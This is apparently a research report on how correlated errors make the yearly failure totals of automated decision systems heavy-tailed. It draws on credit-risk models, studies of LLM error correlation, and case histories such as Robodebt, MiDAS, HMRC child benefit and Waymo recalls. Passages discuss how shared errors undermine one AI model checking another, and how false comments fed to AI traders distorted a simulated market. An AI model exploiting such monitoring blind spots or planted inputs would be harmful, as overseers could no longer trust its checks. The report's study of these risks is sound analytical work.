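score = √λ × Y + √(1 − λ) × Z

Every case in the year shares the same Y, and each has its own Z. Y and the Zs are independent standard normal variables, and λ is the correlation between any two cases' scores. A case fails if its score is below the threshold that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. For p = 0.1%, that threshold is −3.09.

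Once Y is known, only the Zs vary, and cases fail independently. With N for the cumulative normal distribution and N⁻¹ for its inverse, the year's error rate is:

N[(N⁻¹(p) − √λ × Y) / √(1 − λ)]

In a very large portfolio, individual luck averages out and the share of cases that fail settles at this rate. Its distribution over the years is therefore the limiting distribution of the total:

probability that the share is at most x = N[(√(1 − λ) × N⁻¹(x) − N⁻¹(p)) / √λ]

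Turned round, the formula gives the share that only one year in 200 exceeds:

N[(N⁻¹(p) + √λ × N⁻¹(0.995)) / √(1 − λ)]

The correlation between scores (λ) differs from the correlation between failures (ρ). At an error rate of 0.1%, a ρ of 0.001 requires a λ of about 0.065, because a failure needs a score far out in the tail and two weakly correlated scores are seldom both that extreme. The square root of 0.065 is 0.255, and N⁻¹(0.995) is 2.576. The expression in brackets is then −2.52, so the agency's worst year has about 5,900 failures. Using 0.001 for λ by mistake would give about 1,300.

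In this model, a year in which Y is exactly average has about 700 failures, and one in which Y is two standard deviations worse than average has about 3,800. There is no sharp line between good and bad years, but the distribution still has a long tail. For loans with a default rate of 0.1% and a score correlation of 0.4, Vasicek calculates that the one-in-10,000 loss is 31.8 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.7 for a normal distribution. The one-in-10 loss is only 0.12 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.28 for a normal distribution, so a manager who had seen only ten years would probably think the loans very safe.

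### How far the smooth models agree

The beta-binomial and one-factor models both let the error rate vary smoothly, and they agree fairly well in the running example. The two models with a fault agree with neither:

| Total that only one year in … exceeds | Beta-binomial | One-factor | Bad year with 1% probability | Bad year with 0.1% probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3,000 | 2,900 | 950 | 1,020 |
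| 50 | 3,900 | 4,000 | 970 | 1,030 |
| 200 (the worst year) | 5,300 | 5,900 | 10,900 | 1,050 |
| 2,000 | 7,600 | 9,900 | 11,100 | 32,600 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 0.5% | 6,300 | 7,600 | 11,000 | 7,400 |

All four columns have an average of 1,000 failures and a standard deviation of 1,000.

Credit researchers Frey and McNeil (2001) compared smooth models more systematically in *Modelling Dependent Defaults*. They simulated portfolios of up to 10,000 loans, 100,000 times each, with four models matched for default probability and default correlation. The first two were the beta-binomial and one-factor models. The third was the logit-normal model, in which the logarithm of the odds of default follows a normal distribution. The fourth replaced the one-factor model's normal scores with scores from Student's t-distribution, which has heavier tails.

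For 10,000 loans with a default probability of 0.5%, the one-in-20 total was 108 or 109 defaults in all four models. The one-in-100 total ranged from 148 for the beta-binomial to 158 for the logit-normal. For loans with a default probability of 7.5%, the spread at the one-in-100 level was again about 7%. Beyond that level the distributions begin to diverge, and Frey and McNeil say the differences would matter to anyone interested in higher percentiles.

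Frey and McNeil (2003) reach much the same view in a later paper, *Dependent Defaults in Models of Portfolio Credit Risk*. They plot four smooth distributions of the default rate, again with equal mean and correlation, and find that the distributions diverge only after the 99% quantile. They conclude that the exact form of the distribution matters little in practice once the mean and correlation are known. This is reasonable for a bank that looks at one-in-100 losses. But the agency's worst year lies just past that quantile, and the beta-binomial and one-factor figures in the running example already differ there by about 11%.

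The agreement also depends on matching the correlation between failures. In another experiment, the 2001 paper matched only the correlation between scores and changed their distribution from normal to Student's t. In the t version, one random number per year stretches or shrinks all the scores together, so in some years extreme scores are common across the whole portfolio. Among 10,000 loans with a default probability of 0.06%, or six expected defaults, the heaviest-tailed version lowered the one-in-20 total from 14 defaults to 3 and raised the one-in-100 total from 21 to 126. The riskier portfolio looked much safer at the one-in-20 level, just as the agency with the 0.1% fault looks safer than one with independent errors.

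### The widest possible range

Babbs and Johnson (1999), in *Severe Loss Probabilities in Portfolio Credit Risk Models*, asked how far apart two models can be if nothing is assumed beyond the mean, the correlation and exchangeability. They derived exact upper and lower limits on the probability of any given number of defaults. Their numerical example has 1,000 loans, each with a 5% chance of default, and a default correlation of 7.66%. The expected number of defaults is 50 and the standard deviation about 61. They compared three models that banks used at the time with the highest probability that any mixture model allows:

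| Defaults among 1,000 loans | Three standard models | Highest possible in a mixture model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 or more | 13.0% to 15.2% | 40.3% |
| 200 or more | 3.3% to 3.4% | 10.5% |
| 500 or more | 0.04% to 0.11% | 1.5% |
| 750 or more | 0.0004% to 0.0029% | 0.7% |

The lowest possible probability of 200 or more defaults is zero. The three standard models gave nearly the same probability for 200 defaults, so a bank that compared them could easily have believed that the mean and the correlation were enough to determine it. Babbs and Johnson conclude that tail estimates depend much less on those two inputs than one might expect, and a great deal on the assumed shape of the distribution.

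For any number of failures above the mean, the mixture model most likely to reach it has only two possible error rates. For the agency, the worst-year total is highest when the bad year has a probability just over 0.5%, barely enough to count as the one-in-200 year. That total is 1,000 + √199 × 1,000, or about 15,100 failures. No exchangeable model with p = 0.1% and ρ = 0.001 can have a higher one-in-200 total, and mixture models can come within 3% of it.

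Frey and McNeil also describe a different extreme, the model in which total failure is most likely. It is again a mixture of two rates, and at one of them every case fails. In the running example, all million decisions go wrong with a probability of one in a million, and every other year has about 999 failures. The correlation is still 0.001, as in the other models. The worst year has about 1,080 failures, the same as with independent errors, and the expected shortfall over the worst 0.5% of years is only about 1,290. It is hard to tell from either number that the system can fail completely.

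Some researchers use a class of models that is broader than the few standard shapes but narrower than all possible shapes. *Robust Bernoulli Mixture Models for Credit Portfolio Risk* (2024), for example, calculates limits on expected shortfall for mixtures that lie between two standard ones, with 1,000 loans and a default probability of 2%. Such limits are more useful to a planner than the full range, but only if the true distribution lies inside the class.

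There is a fair case for using smooth models for loans. Frey and McNeil say their two-rate mixtures are not realistic descriptions of credit losses, since economies mostly pass through many degrees of good and bad. The case seems weaker for an automated agency. A slow change in the mix of claims would look like the one-factor model, but a faulty update is either in use or it isn't, so a system with one serious hidden fault would come close to having two error rates. It would be hard to tell from the agency's own records which model applies, because in 99 years out of 100 the agency with the 1% fault has a total close to 900.

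### Why a larger system does not help

When all decisions share an error rate, adding more decisions soon stops making the yearly total steadier, or the worst year milder, relative to the number of decisions. Frey and McNeil prove that in a large loan portfolio with one shared factor, the quantile of the total loss grows in proportion to the number of loans.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, carry this result over to AI agents, systems that take actions and don't merely make predictions. Nagaraj works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and Lee at the Federal Reserve Board, though they write for themselves. They consider many agents built on the same underlying model, and let the harm from each agent in one episode be the sum of a shared part and an individual part. The shared part is zero unless a common shock occurs, which happens with probability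 p_sys, and then it averages M per agent. The individual parts are independent and average μ. Expected shortfall is the average over the worst share 1 − τ of episodes. If p_sys is no larger than that share, then as the number of agents grows, the expected shortfall of the harm per agent tends to:

M × p_sys / (1 − τ) + μ

By the law of large numbers, the individual parts average out to μ, so the harm per agent approaches μ in an episode without a shock and M + μ in one with a shock. The worst episodes, a share 1 − τ of the total, include every episode with a shock, and shock episodes make up a fraction p_sys/(1 − τ) of these worst episodes. Averaging over the worst episodes gives the formula, which does not include the number of agents.

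In their example, M is 1, μ is 0.15, p_sys is 3%, and the expected shortfall covers the worst 5% of episodes. As agents are added, expected shortfall approaches 0.03/0.05 + 0.15 = 0.75, while expected harm is 0.03 + 0.15 = 0.18. Simulations with up to 2,048 agents settled at 0.752. Without the common shock, expected shortfall would fall toward 0.15. The parameters are illustrative, as Nagaraj and Lee state, and harm is measured only relative to the size of the shock, so the ratio of about four between 0.75 and 0.18 does not estimate how dangerous real AI agents are. The harm in an episode with a shock is 1.15. Expected shortfall is lower because two fifths of the worst episodes contain no shock.

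The formula also works for the agency, with decisions in place of agents and years in place of episodes. For the 0.1% fault, M is 0.0316, μ is 0.00097 and the share is 0.5%, which gives 0.0316 × 0.001/0.005 + 0.00097, or about 0.73% of decisions (7,300 failures in a million). The exact figure is about 7,400, and the small difference comes from the random variation that remains among a million decisions. At a hundred million decisions a year, that variation would be a tenth as large relative to the total, and the expected shortfall would still be about 0.73% of decisions, or 730,000 failures.

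The formula doesn't apply to the 1% fault, which fails the condition on p_sys because it is more likely than the 0.5% share. Using the formula anyway would give about 21,000 failures, nearly twice the right answer. Once shocks fill the whole of the worst 0.5%, making them more frequent cannot raise its average, so the limit is M + μ, or 10,900.

The theorem mainly extends the older credit results to a new setting, and Nagaraj and Lee describe it as the counterpart of Vasicek's limit. The theorem assumes a common shock and derives the consequences, so it can't show whether AI agents face one, how often it occurs or how large it is.

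They go further on one point, showing that agents can produce a common factor without sharing a model. Suppose each agent adds to its own harm a fraction of the average harm of the others, because it partly follows what they do. If that fraction is constant, it multiplies existing shared risk but creates none. If it rises under stress, it creates shared risk by itself. With individual harm of 0.15, the average harm per agent is about 0.17 when the fraction is 0.1 in calm conditions and 0.375 when it rises to 0.6 under stress, regardless of how many agents there are or how different their models are.

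It is not yet known whether agents follow one another more under stress, and Nagaraj and Lee propose experiments to measure this. The agency's claims are not linked in this way as long as the model decides each one separately. If the model looked up its own earlier decisions as precedents, an early run of mistakes could raise the error rate for the rest of the year.

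## How correlated are the errors of current AI systems?

When AI models answer the same case, their errors are strongly correlated, both across one model's repeated answers and between different models. The agency's yearly total depends instead on how correlated failures are across different cases, which few researchers have measured. The evidence suggests that a model's answers are fairly steady from week to week while its version and instructions stay the same, and that changing either can shift many answers at once.

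### One model answering one case many times

Zhang and Martinez collected 52,500 answers in their judging experiment, from seven models under three prompts. They measured the intraclass correlation, which is the correlation between two answers that a model gives to the same item. Most models accept correct candidate answers more often than incorrect ones, and that difference alone would make the answers to one item look alike, so Zhang and Martinez calculated the correlation separately for correct and incorrect candidates. It ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 on the part of the benchmark where half the candidates were right.

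The formula for the agency's effective number of decisions also shows how many independent answers the repeated ones are worth, with the correlation between answers to one item in place of ρ. With the benchmark's standard prompt, it gives the following for five of the models:

| Model | Correlation | Worth of 3 answers | Worth of 10 answers | Limit, however many answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 0.89 | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.13 |
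| Gemma 4, 26 billion | 0.88 | 1.09 | 1.12 | 1.14 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 0.72 | 1.23 | 1.34 | 1.39 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.71 | 1.24 | 1.35 | 1.41 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.81 | 1.99 |

The correlation has no clear relation to model size. Zhang and Martinez asked the models to rate how hard each item was, but those ratings explained at most 35% of the extra variation between items, and usually much less, so a model's difficulty ratings are a poor guide to the items it keeps getting wrong.

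Consistency can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Zhang and Martinez tried to estimate each model's error rates from its repeated answers, without the human labels. A method that assumed the answers were independent underestimated the errors in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and benchmark part. It underestimated the sum of the false acceptance and false rejection rates by a median of 31 percentage points, because it tended to treat agreement among the ten answers as a sign of accuracy. An agency that estimated p this way would expect far too few failures even in an average year.

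Larger models do not seem to solve this. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's standard answer to a question with 15 further answers generated with some randomness. It called an error self-consistent if all of these answers had the same wrong meaning. It tested Qwen models of 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models of 1 to 70 billion. The larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors, which asking the model again does not reveal, therefore made up a greater share of the larger models' errors. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

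This correlation affects the yearly total only if many people file cases that amount to the same input for the model. If an employer fills in identical forms for 50 workers, the model in effect answers one item 50 times. The earlier example of such batches, with a worst year of roughly 1,500 failures, assumed a correlation of 0.7, near the middle of the measured range.

A model's repeated answers to a problem agree so much largely because some problems are easy for the model and others are hard, as Bay and Yearick found in their logs of models' attempts at mathematics problems. The models made 10,000 independent attempts at each problem, but for estimating a model's accuracy on the whole benchmark, all its attempts at one problem are only about as useful as single attempts at two randomly chosen problems.

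For the small Llama model with a run-to-run correlation of 0.0007, they also checked how much of the correlation between attempts at the same problem comes from difficulty. It has two parts:

total correlation = ρ_b + (1 − ρ_b) × ρ_w

Here ρ_b is the part of the correlation that comes from differences in difficulty, and ρ_w is the run-to-run part. The estimate of ρ_b is 0.402, and adding ρ_w leaves the total at 0.402. The directly measured correlation was 0.401, so difficulty accounts for practically all of it.

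Only the 0.0007 could affect a yearly total, and for this model it is an upper limit. It describes how much the success rate on each problem changed from one session to the next. If some problems became easier while others became harder, the changes would mostly cancel. The correlation between different problems could approach 0.0007 only if all the success rates rose and fell together, and Bay and Yearick do not report whether they did.

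### Different models answering the same case

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* covers far more models. Its largest dataset contains 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, taken from a leaderboard run by HuggingFace, a company that hosts open models. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, which covered 71 models, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often than others. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after the researchers controlled for shared companies and, where known, shared architectures.

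These percentages do not measure how often both models are wrong. When two models are both wrong about a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to grant a claim, they necessarily agree, so the figure would be 100% for any pair. If the agency wants one model to check another, it needs to know whether the two fail on the same claims more often than they would by chance.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure that adjusts for this, called chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA:

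CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 0 means that two models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracy would, and 1 means that they always agree. Observed agreement is the probability that both models pick the same option if each picks at random according to the probabilities it assigns. Chance agreement is the sum of two probabilities, that independent models would both pick the right option and that they would both pick the same wrong option. If the models give the right option average probabilities of q₁ and q₂, and every question has k options, the first is q₁q₂ and the second is (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)/(k − 1).

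In the running example, suppose that a second model checks the first, that both have an error rate of 0.1%, and that a mistake gets through only if both make it. With two options and definite answers, the measure gives:

| Share of the first model's errors that the second also makes | Claims on which the models agree | CAPA | Expected failures that pass both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent) | 99.80% | 0 | 1 |
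| 10% | 99.82% | 0.10 | 100 |
| 50% | 99.90% | 0.50 | 500 |
| 100% | 100% | 1 | 1,000 |

Plain agreement is almost the same whether a check catches nearly every failure or misses half of them. But the agency can learn only about the expected total from a high CAPA, not how much the total varies around it.

Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the trend, though they call their search for causes preliminary.

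Ross and colleagues report a similar trend in their trading scenarios, where more capable models were more correlated in the part of their trades that the price gap did not explain. Whether two models came from the same company made no detectable difference. The analysis used 21 pairs drawn from only seven models, so the pairs are not independent pieces of evidence.

Goel and colleagues took their data from the same HuggingFace leaderboard as *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, so the two studies are only partly independent evidence. *Correlated Errors* also found the same pattern on HELM and in a test where 20 models rated how well CVs matched job descriptions.

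Faulty test questions could produce part of this trend. If the answer key is wrong, every model that gives the right answer appears to make the same mistake. As models improve, they make fewer real errors, so these false ones make up a larger share of the total.

Weaknesses that models share can be hard to separate from problems with the test questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some of this agreement came from real shared weaknesses, such as a tendency to pass over "none of the above" when it was correct. But of the ten hardest questions, two required a document that the prompt did not include, one concerned a ruling from after the models' training, one was ambiguous and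 one had contradictory figures in an answer option.

The 87% isn't directly comparable with the 60% on Helm either. If the 87% is the share of models answering incorrectly that chose the most popular wrong option, a question that only one model missed would count as 100%.

The same study also measured how much correlation reduces the benefit of voting. The majority answer of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help, which seems too strong, because the vote beat 11 of the 15 models and their average accuracy of about 75%. If models with these accuracies had made independent errors, however, a majority of them would have been right on about 98% of the questions. Errors on the same questions, whether from shared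 difficulty or shared misconceptions, removed most of the advantage that voting would have had over the average model.

Tan and colleagues found much less overlap. Of the questions on which one Qwen model made self-consistent errors, a larger Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6%.

This figure is consistent with the higher ones because it includes questions that the second model answered correctly. If the Llama model had been wrong on a fifth of the questions and had repeated the Qwen model's answer in half of those cases, the result would be about 10%. Tan and colleagues also used open questions, which allow many more different wrong answers than a choice among four options. Their measure is more useful to an agency considering a second model, since it gives the share of the first model's errors that the second would repeat.

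Correlated errors between models can also concentrate harm on the same people without changing the number of refusals. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* simulated up to 20 firms filling the same job, each using a randomly chosen language model to rank the applicants. Every firm interviewed its top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random. Some of the excluded applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so error doesn't explain the whole difference.

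### Many decisions based on the same information

Ross and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to the agency's situation, because many copies of one model made decisions using the same material. The copies traded one asset in a simulated market, alongside traders that bought and sold at random. The asset's true value rose from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. The market's error was the average distance between the asset's price and its true value.

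When the AI traders had accurate information, the price moved closer to the true value as their share of the market grew, because they tended to make the same good judgement.

In another version, every AI trader read eight comments in each round, all falsely claiming that the displayed value of the asset was 25% to 30% too high. In a market made up entirely of AI traders, the error reached five to seven times that of a market with only random traders. Only 42% to 68% of orders, depending on the model, pushed the price toward the true value, compared with all of them when the comments were neutral.

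The experiment shows that a shared input can make many decisions wrong at once, but the size of the effect does not carry over to benefit claims. The false comments told the traders to use the lower value, so the models may partly have been following instructions rather than failing to spot a falsehood. Each setting was run only three times. Each order also changed the price that later traders saw, whereas one claimant's result normally has no effect on the next claim.

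The agency's model could still read something false before every decision, such as a guidance note with the wrong income limit. If this raised the error rate sixfold for one month, the year would have about 1,420 failures, well above the 1,080 in the worst year with independent errors.

### The same model from week to week

If a model's error rate drifted during the year for no visible reason, the agency's errors could be correlated that year even without a faulty note or update. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, looked for such drift in one fixed version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. They sent it the same physics problem ten times every three hours for almost three months, 6,930 times in all, and scored each answer from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.63, with no upward or downward trend.

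Daily and weekly cycles accounted for about 20% of the variance in the three-hourly averages. Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that when their servers are busy, providers may save computing power in ways that somewhat reduce quality. Part of the 20% is probably noise, since picking the strongest cycles out of a noisy series will capture some of its variance by chance.

Even if these cycles are real, they would hardly change the agency's yearly total, because every year has about the same number of Monday mornings. They would matter more to someone who tested the model only on Monday mornings. Slower changes would affect the total, but the weekly averages stayed close to the overall mean. With about 560 answers a week, chance alone gives the weekly average a standard deviation of about 0.011, or 3% of the marks the model typically lost. Swings smaller than that would be hard to detect, yet a yearly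 swing of about 3% in the error rate is enough to double the variance of the agency's total failures.

That experiment used only one problem, so it cannot show whether different cases get harder or easier together. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) covers many items but measures ratings rather than errors. It compared chatbots' ratings from different days in the weeks before the November 2026 midterm elections. For every model, ratings differed more between consecutive days than between two runs on the same day. For presidential actions, the extra difference was 0.08 to 0.20 points, and it grew by 0.06 to 0.14 points as the gap increased from one day to 25.

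The jump between consecutive days may have occurred because the order of the items changed daily, while both runs on a given day used identical prompts. This would fit Ali's finding that answers to questions that share a prompt tend to be right or wrong together. But the comparison measures only the size of each change, not its direction. If half the ratings rise and half fall, the drift may be large while the total stays the same.

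*GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to what the agency needs, with right-or-wrong scores on many different tasks. It tested 16 recent models in the second half of August 2026 on about 100 questions, which ranged from identifying birds to decoding ciphers. Most models were tested daily and the more expensive ones less often. Accuracy fluctuated from day to day, sometimes enough to change the ranking of the models, but no model steadily improved or declined.

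Much of this may be chance. Each model got one attempt at each question per run, so the results don't distinguish a real change from random variation. The two DeepSeek models fluctuated most, but their daily averages are noisier because they could not process images and answered only about 35 of the questions.

### When the model itself changes

Updates are a more plausible cause of bad years than unexplained drift. In an earlier trial, Cummins-Mburu and colleagues saw the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol dip slightly two days before the company announced that it had changed the model. One such dip is weak evidence, but they also cite a much larger change that Chen and others found in 2023, when GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between March and June.

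The error rate therefore roughly tripled, from 16% to 49%. In the earlier example of unstable software, the agency's error rate is also three times as high in bad years as in good ones, which gives a worst year of about 1,590 failures. This was one task and an unusually striking result, so we can't treat a tripling as typical of updates, but the example's numbers are plausible.

*Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) describes another abrupt change. It tracked OpenAI's GPT models for 18 months on identical predictions of band gaps, which help determine how well a material conducts electricity. In November 2024, an undocumented update shifted the root-mean-square error by nearly half a unit within a day. Since this measure combines the errors on many predictions, many of them probably changed together. If an agency rented its model from a provider, a common shock like this would change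 its decisions from one day to the next without the agency having changed anything.

Related versions of a model can also share many errors. On Helm, two Llama models, one apparently built by adding vision to a model like the other, gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. If a new version repeats the old one's errors, someone who applies again after a wrong refusal will be wrongly refused again. The yearly total stays the same as long as the new version fails on equally many claims, whether or not they are the same ones.

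There is still little evidence on how errors correlate over time and across versions. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), which proposes a procedure for auditing the brands that chatbots recommend, notes that researchers have only recently begun to study systematically how stable a model is over time when its version is supposedly unchanged. To estimate ρ for the agency, someone would have to run a large, fixed set of different cases on many days and through several updates, and compare the variation in the total number of failures with what independent errors would produce.

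Daily benchmarks could provide some of this. But with about 100 questions and 15 days of results, they would reliably detect only swings of roughly 10% or more in a model's error rate. A yearly swing of that size would already raise the agency's worst year to about 1,290 failures.

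## What have mass failures looked like in automated and in human decision systems?

In the best-documented mass failures, one faulty rule, data source or software release caused many wrong decisions, and the people in charge took from a few weeks to several years to stop it. Several of these systems applied simple arithmetic or matched two sets of records without AI, so they are evidence about mass automation in general. Officials working by hand have also made the same mistake thousands of times, usually because they shared rules, guidance or training.

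### Rules that were wrong from the start

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government raised debts against welfare recipients under its Income Compliance Program, known as Robodebt. The program compared the income people had reported with their tax records. Entitlement depended on fortnightly income, but the tax office recorded annual income. If someone did not explain a mismatch, the agency spread the annual income evenly over the fortnights. A person who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and then honestly claimed benefits while out of work would seem to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those on benefits.

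The agency used averaging in 525,648 debts, about 70% of those it raised under the program, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Services Australia's Income Compliance Program* (2021). The government later accepted that averaging was not a sufficient legal basis for a debt. Services Australia's *Information about Robodebt* confirms that the agency refunded such debts or reduced them to zero. Some recipients may still have owed part of the money, so the 70% is the share of debts without a sufficient legal basis, not the share with a wrong amount.

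Robodebt is consistent with a steady, high error rate. It produced about 170,000 debts a year. If each debt independently had a 70% chance of being based on income averaging, the expected number of such debts would be about 120,000 a year, with a standard deviation of about 190, and the worst year would be less than 1% above the average. The real totals must have varied more because the program grew in stages, but the harm came from the high average rather than an unusually bad year.

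Automation raised the number of decisions as well as the error rate. Before Robodebt, staff investigated about 20,000 of the highest-risk files a year and averaged income only as a last resort. Even if all 20,000 had ended in an unsound debt, that would have been a sixth of Robodebt's yearly total.

When the fault was found depends on whose discovery counts. The program was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary of the official inquiry. The fully automated version had begun only that September. The government continued the program for almost three more years, so most of the delay came after the problem was known. NACC's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026), from Australia's anti-corruption commission, concludes that an official intentionally misled the Ombudsman, or tried to, partly by leaving out legal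 advice from 2014.

Correcting the error took another year. The agency had not recorded which debts relied on averaging, so staff had to examine them one by one. It kept collecting each debt until someone had classified it. Its count of affected debts rose from about 470,000 in May 2020 to the final 525,648 in August. Most people had received their refund or had their debt cancelled by November 2020.

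Michigan's unemployment agency had a similar failure with fraud accusations. Between October 2013 and August 2015, its computer system, MiDAS, identified suspected fraud and in many cases imposed the penalty without a human decision. The agency later reviewed the cases that nobody had appealed. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that the agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator. That is about 44,100 reversals in 62,784 cases, or 70%. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported a higher figure, 93%, from an earlier review of only some of the cases.

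Most people whose fraud findings the agency reversed had received money they were not entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud. A reversal therefore means that the fraud accusation was wrong, though the agency may have been right that it had overpaid.

The agency stopped making automatic fraud decisions 22 months after it began and finished its review two years later. In February 2019, about 500 people still had not claimed their refunds, according to the State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019).

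Data from those 22 months alone show a steady high error rate, but someone with a 20-year record of Michigan's fraud findings would probably see two terrible years and call them a shock. A model of yearly totals has to treat a faulty rule as either a steady rate or a shock, and the choice depends partly on how long the record is and how long the rule stays in force.

### The check that HMRC removed

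HMRC, the UK tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. In August 2025 it began a large programme to suspend payments to parents who, according to flight records, had been abroad for at least 12 weeks. The records showed bookings, not departures, and covered only air travel. A parent who cancelled a trip, or flew out and came home by ferry, could therefore appear to have emigrated. Parents in Northern Ireland who flew home to Dublin and crossed the land border had the same problem.

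HMRC suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. By April 2026 it had cleared 14,156 of them, or 59%, either because it confirmed they were eligible or because payroll records showed they were working in the UK, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). Another 38% were ineligible, and the rest of the cases were still open.

In a pilot the year before, HMRC had wrongly suspended 1,411 of 3,656 payments, or 39%. The other 61% were ineligible, compared with 50% in its other child benefit checks, so HMRC saw the result as support for suspending payments immediately, not as a malfunction.

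The clearest difference between the pilot and the rollout is that HMRC stopped checking payroll records before suspending payments. It had planned to use experienced staff, but they were not available in time, and it judged the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. HMRC brought back a simpler version of the check at the end of October, which cleared 5,327 people, 38% of those it had wrongly suspended. If it had done this check before suspending payments and nothing else had changed, about 48% of the remaining suspensions would still have been wrong, so the missing check explains only part of the rise in the share of wrong suspensions from 39% to 59%.

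The travel data also went back five years instead of one, which HMRC had not planned and noticed only after the rollout began. This made some absurd matches more likely, such as suspending a claim because a parent had been abroad before the child was born. HMRC attributes the lower share of ineligible claims mainly to a later decision to let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents. If so, some of the 14,156 may not have been eligible. The National Audit Office warns that the two rounds are hard to compare. When it also counted people whom the payroll check had cleared before any suspension, the share rose from 46% to 59%.

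This looks like a swing in the error rate. If the two rounds were two equally likely years, the average rate of wrong suspensions would be about 49% and the swing, c, about 21%, though two rounds are far too few for a reliable estimate. That swing is close to the 20% in the running example, which led to about 1,600 failures in the agency's worst year.

The error rate depends on which decisions one counts. The 14,156 wrong suspensions were 59% of all suspensions but affected only 0.2% of the families receiving child benefit. The second figure is twice the error rate that sounded very good in the running example.

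HMRC increased the number of enquiries before it had much feedback. It opened about 2,000 in the first seven weeks and more than 20,000 in the next seven, although claimants had a month to reply to its letters. Calls from claimants rose from 132 in the week of 15 September to 3,205 six weeks later. HMRC realised around mid-October that it had to act, but it opened more enquiries in the week of 20 October than in any other week, and stopped only at the end of the month. It had closed 76% of the eligible cases by mid-November and 93% by the end of December.

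Whether this was an automated failure is debatable. HMRC told the National Audit Office that it did not use automated decision-making and that its staff decided on every suspension, using guidance. But OECD's *HMRC AI System Wrongly Cuts Child Benefits for Thousands* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, classes the program as an AI system because it automatically tracked and flagged people. Staff may well have made the final decisions, but they relied on the same incomplete flight data for thousands of families, so the errors had a common cause either way.

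### One software release on every car

Waymo had designed its driverless taxis in the United States not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 it released software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. After that, some cars stopped for a school bus with flashing lights but drove on too soon because the software treated them as being in the bus's way. According to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that Waymo filed with NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, it deployed the release widely in mid-September and later traced the first known event to 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October while studying a rise in such events, and Waymo corrected all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November.

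This is the clearest example of a common shock among these cases, because one update exposed the whole fleet to the same fault within weeks. The feature that kept vehicles from blocking buses was older than the update and had not caused this behaviour before. It became dangerous only when combined with the new prediction method.

CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* reports that Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions, while police had seen at least 20 violations. Waymo did not report how many times its cars had encountered a stopped school bus, so the share of encounters that went wrong is unknown. The recall form lists 100% of the vehicles as having the defect because they all had the same software, so that figure does not measure how often the cars drove past stopped buses.

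On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected water on a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit, slowed down and drove in anyway. That same day, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo's recall covered 3,791 vehicles and software dating back to March 2022, so the flaw may have been present for four years before a car met the conditions that exposed it. Waymo was still working on the final remedy in May.

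Only one flooding event is on record, too few to choose a model with any confidence. But heavy rain can flood many roads in a city at once, so failures from this flaw would probably come in groups, with none in most weeks and several in a bad storm. The weather would cause this grouping, since the software would stay the same. In June, NHTSA (2026) acknowledged another Waymo recall, covering 3,871 vehicles that might drive into closed construction zones on freeways.

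| Case | Decisions affected | Share wrong | Time until noticed | Time until put right | Closest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | about 750,000 debts | 70% | about 18 months, counting to heavy public criticism | over 5 years | steady high rate |
| MiDAS | 62,784 fraud findings | 70% | at most 22 months | nearly 4 years, longer for some refunds | steady high rate |
| UK child benefit | 23,794 suspensions | 59% | about 10 weeks | about 5 months for most | swing in the rate |
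| Waymo, school buses | unknown, 3,067 cars | unknown | a few weeks | about 2 months | common shock |
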